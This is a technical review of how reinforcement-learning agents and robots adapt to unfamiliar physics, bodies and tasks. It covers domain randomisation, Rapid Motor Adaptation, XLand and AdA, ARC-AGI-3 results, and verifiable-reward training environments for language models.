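| Al-Shedivat and colleagues, legs | Two legs weaken over seven episodes | Different legs, same schedule |
| Al-Shedivat and colleagues, wrestling | Opponents of varying skill | Different opponents, rounds of 3 to 90 episodes |
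| Nagabandi and colleagues, simulated runner | One disabled joint per run | A different joint, or a switch during the run |
| Nagabandi and colleagues, real robot | Three surfaces | Lost leg, slopes, loads, position errors |
| Xie and colleagues | Target, wind or load changes between episodes | Nothing, as the agent learns throughout |
| Yang | None | Stronger gravity or weaker motors |

Only the last row and the real robot involve kinds of change that were clearly absent from training, and Yang's agent needed tens of thousands more frames to recover. Tests with unfamiliar rates of change are even rarer. The wrestling experiment varied how long each version of an opponent lasted, but Xie and colleagues trained and evaluated their agents at the same rate of change. Research on damaged walking robots shows a similar pattern. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), many studies cover a range of predefined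 faults, and more recent methods try to handle failures outside the training distribution.

Some tests also make change easier to notice than it would be in practice. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, list 11 earlier models of changing environments. In six of them, the agent is told that something has changed, and in two of those it also learns the new value of whatever changed. Their software lets an experimenter train an agent in a fixed world, test it in a changing one, and decide how much to tell it about the changes.

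The choice of score can also hide failures. Run and Ding point out that two agents can have similar average returns even if one recovers immediately after each change and the other fails badly before recovering. They recommend reporting performance before and after each change, the time to recover, and the effect of leaving outdated evidence in the agent's memory.

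## Do policies trained on varied simulations work on real robots?

A real robot is a harder test than a simulated change, because it differs from its simulator in ways nobody has measured or thought to vary. A policy trained in simulation can cope with these differences by being robust, which means moving in one way that works in many conditions, or by adapting its movements to what it observes. A successful run doesn't show which of these happened, so an experimenter has to remove the policy's memory, or whatever else it uses to infer the conditions, and measure how much worse it performs.

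### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to carry out two kinds of move: flipping the cube to bring another face to the top, and rotating the top face by a quarter turn. The policy was a recurrent network trained with PPO entirely in simulation.

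In ordinary domain randomisation, an engineer chooses the range of each parameter. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which starts from a single environment based on measurements of the physical robot and adjusts the ranges as follows:

1. Choose one parameter, such as gravity or the size of the cube, and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
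2. Run the policy in this environment and record how many goals it reaches.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

Other training episodes used random values for every parameter. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

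ADR is also a curriculum, because the ranges grow only when the policy can handle their edges. In simulation, a policy trained this way improved much faster than policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges, and wider fixed ranges made training slower. But ADR tests one edge at a time, so it doesn't show that the policy can cope when several parameters are extreme at once. The ranges also grow according to what the policy can do, which may have little to do with how reality differs from the simulator.

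The fairest comparison on the physical hand used an easier task, turning a plain block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. Two policies had the same network and settings, and each trained for about 14 days. The one trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The one trained with ADR averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A third policy, which trained for longer on still wider ranges, averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

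The hand-chosen ranges came from an earlier project, and the hardware and simulator had changed since. A policy from that project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the researchers retested it. Part of ADR's advantage may therefore be that its wider ranges still covered the hand after these changes.

Each policy had ten attempts at the cube on the physical hand. Every attempt started with a solved cube, and the policy had to perform the same scramble, which is about as hard as undoing it. The full scramble took 43 moves (26 quarter-turns and 17 flips), and the half scramble was the first 22 moves.

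| Policy | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months of training, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above, no sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy solved a fully scrambled Rubik's Cube in two of ten attempts, using sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned. When cameras had to supply this information, it never solved a full scramble. The policies that trained for months also used more computing power and went through several changes of network and settings, so wider ranges of simulated conditions are only one possible reason for their success. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

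### Does the hand's policy adapt?

The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) treats ADR as a way to train robust policies. Akkaya and colleagues went further, arguing that a network with limited capacity cannot memorise a separate solution for every environment in ADR's wide distribution, so a network with memory will learn to identify its environment while acting, as in recurrent meta-RL.

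They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials, in which the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds each. The policy was also most likely to fail early on. The researchers then disturbed the trials after the 10th and 30th flips, in three different ways:

- When they wiped the network's memory, the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. It rarely failed, probably because the cube was already in a good position.
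- When they changed the simulated physics but kept the memory, the policy slowed down and failed more often than after a memory wipe. Its memory still described the old conditions, so it probably made movements that no longer suited the new ones.
- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start, perhaps because its memory was slow to change or because it had less time to learn about the fault.

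The memory wipe is the most direct evidence of adaptation, because the environment stayed the same, but it also erased short-term information such as the cube's speed, which the policy did not observe directly. In a separate analysis, the researchers trained a small network to predict, from the policy's memory alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial and rose to more than 80% within seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

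None of these tests took place on the physical hand. In separate tests on that hand, the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several moves each time, but the researchers did not measure success rates or repeat the tests with a policy that had no memory. The policies in the physical comparisons all had memory, so those comparisons show that wider training ranges can help on real hardware, but not how much of the benefit came from adaptation.

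### Inferring the physics from half a second of movement

A walking robot has less time to adapt than a robotic hand, because it may fall within a second. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method designed for this problem and tested on a 12 kg four-legged robot. Unlike OpenAI's method, it trains the policy separately from the network that infers the conditions.

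In the first phase, the simulator gives the policy information that a real robot wouldn't have. A list *e* of 17 numbers describes the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses them into eight numbers, *z*, and the policy π uses these together with the robot's state *x* and its previous action:

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = μ(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>),  *a*<sub>*t*</sub> = π(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *z*<sub>*t*</sub>)

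Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so *z* comes to contain whatever helps the policy choose its actions.

In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module φ, learns to estimate *z* from the last half-second of states and actions. It can do this because the same motor command produces a different movement on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. Training minimises the squared difference between the module's estimate and the true *z*, which is available in simulation. The robot walks using the module's own estimates during this phase, so the module learns from the stumbles its mistakes cause. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second, with all weights frozen.

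Indoors, the researchers compared the complete system with the same policy without the module, usually in five trials per task, and found that removing the module made performance substantially worse. The complete system carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training had included at most 6 kg. It also stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials and crossed two kinds of foam in all of them. Without the module, the robot could walk on a plain wooden floor and rarely fell when carrying loads, but it stopped moving forward when they exceeded 8 kg.

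The outdoor tests used only the complete system. It never failed on sand, mud or tall grass, succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and got down a flight of stairs in 70%, although training included no stairs. These results show how well the whole system transfers, but not how much of its success comes from the module and how much from the policy's robustness.

Even the indoor comparison exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because it removes *z* from a policy that had learned to rely on it. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained without *z* and made robust by ordinary domain randomisation. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison only in simulation, where the physical conditions changed about once a second.

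| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Same policy, module switched off | 52.1% |
| Ordinary domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Network that estimates the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| Policy given the true *z* | 76.2% |

Adaptation therefore improved on a policy trained to be robust by about 11 percentage points, roughly half of the 21-point gap between having the module on and off. Estimating *z* also worked better than estimating the physical parameters themselves. Different combinations of load and friction can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so the policy can choose the right action without identifying which combination is present.

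Recordings from the real robot show the module inferring changes in conditions. When the robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet and began to slip, parts of the module's estimate changed, and they stayed at their new values after the robot regained its rhythm. The robot crossed the oily patch in 90% of runs. The estimate also changed when the researchers threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back.

An independent test supports the simulation results. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, trained several controllers for a different four-legged robot on flat ground, using the same randomisation for each. They tested the controllers in simulation on five kinds of terrain, with the robot's body mass set at up to three times normal. Their version of Rapid Motor Adaptation succeeded in 81.7% of runs on average, compared with 47.2% for a policy with no adaptation. At three times the normal body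 mass, it succeeded in 36.4% of runs, while the policy without adaptation never succeeded.

Yang and colleagues' method, CARO, succeeded in 64.5% of runs at that mass. It gives the policy a running estimate of the difference between the robot's joint movements and those that a simple physical model predicts. This estimate comes from equations of motion, so it doesn't depend on a learned module recognising conditions beyond its training. On the real robot, CARO carried 8.5 kg, whereas the policy without adaptation fell with 6.5 kg. The researchers did not test Rapid Motor Adaptation on the real robot.

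### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Training without any variation can work well in simulation yet fail completely on hardware. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one policy without randomisation. In simulation, it stayed upright about as well as the other policies and was only slightly slower. On the physical robot, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and the robot fell at once. Similarly, when the network that located the Rubik's cube in camera images was trained without randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

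Ranges can also be too wide, because a policy that can't identify the current conditions learns cautious behaviour as a compromise between them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid. The humanoid's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

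*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on narrow and wide ranges of conditions for a 19 kg two-legged robot. The narrow ranges included added loads of up to 3 kg and friction between 0.4 and 1.2, while the wide ranges included loads of up to 20 kg and friction between 0.05 and 1.5. The researchers trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another, first with a 15 kg load and then on a floor with a friction of 0.25. Only the wide ranges included these test conditions.

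| Training | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges with Rapid Motor Adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator fitted to the test conditions | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in a learned simulator | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained on wide ranges walked on its knees. This kept it stable across the whole range, but the researchers counted it as a failure because they wanted upright walking. With the same wide ranges, Rapid Motor Adaptation produced a policy that usually walked upright, though its success under the heavy load varied greatly between training runs. This comparison separates the two abilities better than most because both policies trained on the same range of conditions, but only one could infer which conditions it was in. The adaptive policy still followed commands less accurately and used more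 power than the retrained one.

Wider ranges therefore hurt performance less when the policy can adapt. This may explain why very wide ranges helped the robot hand, whose policy had memory, but made this walking policy too cautious. ADR also widens the ranges gradually, so the policy doesn't have to learn everything at once.

The overview *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's physical properties first and then randomising only what remains uncertain. OpenAI's researchers similarly calibrated their simulated hand before widening the ranges. But measurements can be wrong. In the slippery-floor test, the fitting procedure estimated friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the policy trained with that value failed every time. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits, because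 a wide range helps little if training almost never draws values close to the true one.

Dai and colleagues adapt the policy to the robot's new conditions, so they don't have to choose a wide range in advance. They collect about 30 minutes of the robot's movement in those conditions, using 20 different policies, and fit a neural network to predict how it moves. They then retrain the original policy in this learned simulator. On the physical robot, the policy trained on narrow ranges failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oily floor. The retrained policy succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on the oily floor. They did not test the wide-range policy or Rapid Motor Adaptation on hardware. Retraining changes the weights and needs half an hour of data, so it can't help a robot immediately after it steps on oil.

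### One policy for many bodies

Rapid Motor Adaptation uses half a second of history, which is enough to detect a slippery floor. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI wanted a policy that could also identify what kind of body it was controlling. They trained one policy on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The robots varied in their joints, proportions and masses, and none was a copy of a commercial robot.

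The policy is a transformer trained over a series of attempts, as in RL², so it keeps its memory when the robot falls and starts again. To save computation, the network processes its history in segments and passes stored results from one segment to the next. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, for example, the policy can use information from up to 18 seconds earlier.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated versions of ten existing robots that it had never controlled. They scored each robot by how far it moved towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 on its first attempt and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained for each robot. A transformer that received a description of the robot's body, but remembered only about a second, averaged 0.78. A recurrent network trained like LocoFormer averaged 0.37, so the type of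 memory mattered as well as the training.

Practice helped most on TRON1, the two-legged robot that Dai and colleagues also used. TRON1 has no ankles and is hard to balance. LocoFormer's score on it rose from 0.87 to 0.96. This gain is evidence of adaptation because the weights and the robot stayed the same. The high first-attempt scores could reflect either robustness or very fast adaptation.

The tests on real robots included more drastic changes:

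- When the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds.
- With the lower parts of its legs cut off, a robot stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward.
- When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it started to walk. When they unlocked them, it went back to rolling.
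- A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

Training had not included three-legged robots or legs cut short in this way. The changes in behaviour during a run look like adaptation, because a policy with one fixed way of moving probably would not switch from rolling to walking and back. But these were demonstrations, with no success rates and no repeat runs with the memory wiped. Luck could also partly explain why one robot walked on its third attempt. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot.

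### Assembly by touch

Assembly is difficult to simulate because tiny errors in shape or friction can make a part jam. *CoRMA* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) adapts Rapid Motor Adaptation to three assembly tasks: inserting a peg, fitting a gear and threading a nut.

During training, the simulator gives the policy six numbers that describe the contact between the parts, rather than physical properties such as friction. Four indicate whether the parts have touched, are pressing sideways, are sliding into place or are jamming, and two give the direction of contact. A transformer learns to infer these numbers from recent forces, movements and actions. It also learns to represent similar kinds of contact similarly, even across different tasks. On the real arm, the policy uses the transformer's estimates, without a camera or any change to its weights.

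The researchers compared CoRMA with FORGE, an existing method for training assembly policies, which they retrained and ran on the same arm. They added errors of about 3 mm to the target position to imitate an imperfect camera.

| Task | CoRMA, simulation | CoRMA, real arm | FORGE, simulation | FORGE, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 60% | 50% (11 of 22) | 99% | 12.5% (3 of 24) |
| Fit a gear | 92.5% | 65% (13 of 20) | 100% | 25% (5 of 20) |
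| Thread a nut | 91% | 59% (16 of 27) | 67.5% | 0% (0 of 20) |

CoRMA did better than FORGE on all three tasks on the real arm, though there were too few trials to be sure by how much. On two of the tasks, FORGE had done better in simulation. FORGE was designed for a different arm, so these results may not reflect what it can do on that arm.

The real-arm results don't show how much CoRMA gains from adapting. CoRMA differs from FORGE in both its inference network and its training information, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on the arm with that network switched off. It infers contact conditions such as jams, which can appear and disappear within moments, whereas friction or a robot's mass may stay the same throughout a task. Some of CoRMA's advantage may therefore come from sensing the current contact more accurately rather than from learning about unfamiliar physics. The tests also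 used only the three tasks from training.

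## Do agents cope with tasks unlike any they trained on?

The robots in the last section met unfamiliar conditions, but most were still doing the job they had trained for, such as walking or fitting a gear. Changing the job itself is a harder test, and how much harder depends on what the experimenter holds out of training. The easiest case is a new level of a familiar game, such as a maze with a new layout. The experimenter can also change the rules so that familiar objects have new effects, or hold out a whole family of tasks, such as every task that involves opening a door. The hardest case is a new domain, such as a video game with its own graphics, rules and aims.

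### New games in a familiar world

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment built by DeepMind. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. The world sets the terrain and the starting positions of cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The game gives each player a goal made up of simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". These relations can be combined into more than 10<sup>37</sup> different two-player games. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and a player earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met. The agent receives a camera image and a description of its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

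Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so a filter tests each one first. The current agent and a policy that acts at random each play the task ten times, and the agent trains on it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by a set margin.
- The random policy does badly on average.

The system trained a population of agents and adjusted the filter's thresholds by copying and varying the settings of the more successful agents. It did this for five generations, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Without the filter, the score on the agents' weaker tasks (the 10th percentile) fell by about 65%.

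The main test used 11,746 tasks whose games and worlds the agents had not trained on. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of them, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person. But a task counted towards the 95% if the agent was rewarded on just one of 900 steps, so the figure is better evidence that the agent could earn some reward on a wide range of tasks than that it did them well.

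Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Some contained situations that the training generator could not produce. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, although every training world had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. The agent may not have planned this, since the researchers suggest that it might just throw things around when it doesn't know what to do.

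The agent failed when it had to build several ramps. It also fell into a chasm that it could not climb out of, a kind of trap that never occurred in training. In another task, a second player followed the agent everywhere, but the agent never led that player to the required floor.

The researchers trained the agent further on some of the hand-made tasks, for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes per task. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached about 9%. The agent also learned to lead the other player to the right floor. Its earlier varied training had therefore given it a good starting point for these tasks, but it had to change its weights to make full use of that training.

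### New rules to discover

The XLand agent was given its goal, and objects always behaved in the same way. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that the agent might have to discover. For example, when certain objects come together, they may be replaced by a new one. In one test task, the player has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The player has to experiment, and can use what it learns because the same task restarts several times.

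The new agent, AdA, was trained in the same way as RL². It kept its memory across one to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and its weights were frozen during tests. The largest training pool contained 25 billion tasks.

AdA's curriculum was a version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) that scored each task only by the errors in AdA's value predictions on the last attempt, because large errors on earlier attempts may only mean that the agent was exploring. PLR and a simpler filter like XLand's both did much better than drawing tasks uniformly from the pool, so a good part of the benefit probably came from skipping tasks that were far too easy or too hard. PLR's advantage over the filter was greatest when the agent had many attempts.

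Adaptation also depended on memory. AdA used a transformer that could draw on roughly the last 1,800 steps. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size could not adapt to these tasks, but it reached most of the transformer's performance when it could look up stored records of earlier moments. This fits the earlier labelling experiments.

AdA attempted 1,000 new tasks from the training generator, and only its last attempt at each was scored. On more than 80% of the tasks, it did better when it had more attempts. With a single attempt, it scored the same as an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at first tries. AdA kept improving for up to 13 attempts, about twice as many as in training. To improve beyond that, it had to train with up to 24 attempts per task, and a longer memory helped further.

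AdA may not have explored as well as it could have. It was told how many attempts it would get, but its first-attempt score was the same whether it had one attempt or eight. An ideal agent with seven attempts left might give up some reward at first to learn more about the task, as in the eleven-lever task. The researchers note that giving up early reward may not be worthwhile in XLand, or that training may have discouraged it by rewarding every attempt and discounting later rewards.

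### How AdA compared with people

The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rule they might meet. Median scores rose with more attempts for both AdA and the people, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the people over the first few attempts.

This comparison is a better guide to the rate of improvement than to skill, because some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. It also doesn't account for the difference in preparation, since AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, while the people had a short practice session and a lifetime of experience elsewhere.

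That experience probably helped most on the tasks that AdA failed. In "Spacer tool", the player has to push two objects together with a third, because lifting or touching either of the two destroys it. People could do this, but AdA could not, and the researchers say that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. In "Transform to transport", the player has to turn a fragile object into something that can be carried safely, move it, and then change it back.

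Neither a human demonstration nor further training on the hand-made tasks helped AdA with either task. The XLand agent, by contrast, learned to lead the other player after 30 minutes of further training. Both tasks use familiar objects and kinds of rule, but require combining them in a way AdA had almost never practised.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Bauer and colleagues tested transformers with between 6 million and 265 million parameters. Larger ones scored higher, especially with more attempts and on the hardest tasks. But they needed more computation per step, and when every network had the same computing budget, one with about 57 million parameters did best.

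The largest networks also needed help to start learning. The 265-million-parameter network did much worse than one with 23 million parameters when both were trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent its first four billion steps partly imitating an already trained agent.

Increasing the training pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion improved scores on new tasks, and the larger of the two networks tested gained more. Variety within the pool also seemed to matter. When all the tasks took place in one empty room, performance began to fall once the network had more than 42 million parameters. When the same number of tasks was spread over varied terrain, performance was still improving at 75 million. However, the two sets of agents had learned from different teachers, so terrain may not be the only reason for the difference.

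### Machines that a random generator rarely builds

In every level of Kinetix, the physics simulator from the earlier experiments on loss of plasticity, the agent must make the green shape touch the blue shape without touching a red one. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on random levels for five billion steps, using Sampling for Learnability to choose among them. They tested the agents on hand-designed levels from a set of 74, which includes a pinball table, a catapult and a walking robot.

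The agents had never seen these levels. The generator could in principle produce all of them, but it would almost never assemble a pinball table by chance. The test therefore measures whether skills learned on random arrangements of shapes carry over to machines that people designed for a purpose.

The agents solved most of the small hand-designed levels and some of the medium ones on the first attempt. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, partly because random levels of that size are more often impossible to solve, which leaves less to learn from. The agents could see everything about a level and had no memory, so they succeeded by using a broadly useful policy rather than by adapting in context. As in XLand, they were also a good starting point for further training. They learned difficult levels with far less experience than agents trained from scratch, and solved some on which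 those agents made no progress.

### New families of tasks

Meta-World, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes two standard tests, ML10 and ML45, that keep whole families of tasks out of training. Grigsby and colleagues' agents failed on the held-out tasks. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 50% on the held-out families, up to about 40 percentage points higher than the methods they compared it with, including RL², MAML, PEARL, variBAD and several transformer agents.

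METTA's memory is a small network that keeps learning while the agent acts, although the rest of the agent's weights are frozen. At each step, METTA converts its latest observation, previous action and previous reward into two vectors, *k* and *v*. It then adjusts the memory's weights *M* so that the memory gets better at predicting *v* from *k*:

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − η<sub>*t*</sub> ∇<sub>*M*</sub> ½‖*f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*k*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *v*<sub>*t*</sub>‖²

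Here *f<sub>M</sub>* is the memory network and η<sub>*t*</sub> is the size of the adjustment. During training, METTA learns to construct *k* and *v* so that storing their relationship helps the policy. The memory resets to its initial weights at the start of each episode, but METTA keeps a summary of every earlier episode for later use.

Najar and colleagues tested how much this learning contributed by switching off the memory updates and keeping the summaries. This made little difference on ML10's held-out families, where the agent can see where the goal is and so mainly has to recognise the kind of task. The updates mattered much more in a maze with rare rewards and in a pushing task with a hidden goal. In the pushing task, the version without updates was still behind after 25 episodes.

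However, the maze and pushing tests differed from training only in their starting positions or goals, so the strongest evidence for METTA's learning memory comes from familiar kinds of task. Its success on new families of task must depend mostly on something else, possibly the summaries or general skill with the robot arm. The competing methods also ran with their default settings, so some of METTA's lead may reflect how well those settings suited the tests.

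The table compares what was new in these tests with what stayed the same.

| Test | Held out | Familiar from training |
|---|---|---|
| XLand, main test | Games and worlds | Objects, physics and controls |
| XLand, hand-made tasks | Particular games, and some situations the generator could not produce | Objects, physics and controls |
| AdA, hand-made tasks | Particular combinations of rules, goals and layouts | Objects, controls and kinds of rule |
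| Kinetix | Hand-designed levels | Goal, parts and physics |
| METTA on ML10 and ML45 | Families of tasks | Robot arm, controls and visible goals |

All of these agents learned from scratch in a single simulator and were tested in the same one, so none of them faced a new domain.

### A head start from pretraining

SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind announced in November 2025, faced a much bigger change. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built it on Gemini, Google's family of large pretrained models, and trained it to follow instructions in 3D video games. They tested it in games it had not trained on and in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates an explorable environment from a prompt. They report in *SIMA 2* that its skills carried over to both.

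These tests use whole games and worlds that were left out of SIMA 2's training as a player, but Gemini had already learned from a vast amount of other data, which may include descriptions and pictures of a popular game. Genie 3's worlds are newly generated, so they can't have been in that data, but Gemini would still recognise a tree or a house in them. SIMA 2 also receives its goal as an instruction, so it doesn't have to work out what the goal is.

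Pretraining therefore probably accounts for much of the transfer, though success in unseen games can't show how much. Researchers could measure its contribution by giving the same game training to a network that starts with random weights. Testing Gemini without game training would show what that training adds.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, also removes the instructions. It is a set of abstract, turn-based games in which the player has to explore and work out the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it needs.

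Scores were very low at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, gives the result for GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks after the test. The later figures come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
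| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

Not all recent models perform this well. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 was not interactive, and its puzzles supplied all the information needed to solve them. A model that can solve such puzzles may evidently still be unable to find the information it needs by acting.

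Much of GPT-6's success depended on what it could remember, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra, one version of the model, could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In a second setup, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, with long histories condensed, and its best score rose to 99.9%. At the setting with no extra reasoning, it scored 35.2% in the first setup and 96.7% in the second. Memory was therefore as important here as it was for AdA.

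Astra's notes give some idea of how it adapted. It wrote down where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take next, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote programs to model the games and search for solutions. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and predicting the guards' movements.

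Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. In the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. AdA had matched people's rate of improvement, but only in a world where it had trained for billions of steps. Astra had to work out these games from the beginning.

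The test holds out individual games and their rules, but not necessarily the genre. The scores come from unpublished games, but ARC Prize publishes others in the same format, and developers could train models on those or on similar games of their own. All the games have fixed goals and no randomness, so an action that works once will work again in the same situation. An agent that has understood such a game can plan with confidence, which it often can't do when outcomes depend on chance or the rules change partway through.

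## Do changing environments make language models reason and adapt better?

GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a language model can adapt to unfamiliar games, but we can't tell from the score which part of the training made this possible. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that the developers of leading coding agents disclose little about how they design training environments. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from much smaller models, which researchers can train in several ways and compare.

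### When every attempt earns the same reward

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a language model usually makes several attempts at each problem. A program gives each attempt a reward, and training compares it with the other attempts in the group. A common method, GRPO, calculates

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) / (σ + ε)

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, *r̄* and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

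Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the numerator is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the numerator is zero for every attempt, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

When the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. This is 99% when *p* is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.9 and only 8% when it is 0.99. The model therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it masters them. It learns just as little from problems that are far too hard, as the learnability score reflects. Some training methods discard problems on which all attempts earn the same reward, but only after the model has spent time on them.

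### Four hundred problem generators

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed set with 400 hand-built environments. Each one combines a question template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that checks answers. The problems include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles, finding integrals, and working out by hand what a competition programmer would write code to calculate.

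The checker can be reliable even when the problem is hard, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, the generator creates an integration problem by making up a function and differentiating it. The model must find a function with that derivative, and the checker only needs to differentiate the model's answer.

The difficulty of each environment follows the model's results:

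1. Start every environment at difficulty 0.
2. For each new problem, pick an environment at random, then pick a difficulty at random from its current range.
3. Record the model's accuracy at the top of the range.
4. After attempts at about eight problems of that difficulty, raise the top by one level if accuracy is at least 90%. Then start a new record.
5. Once the range covers four levels, raise the bottom along with the top.

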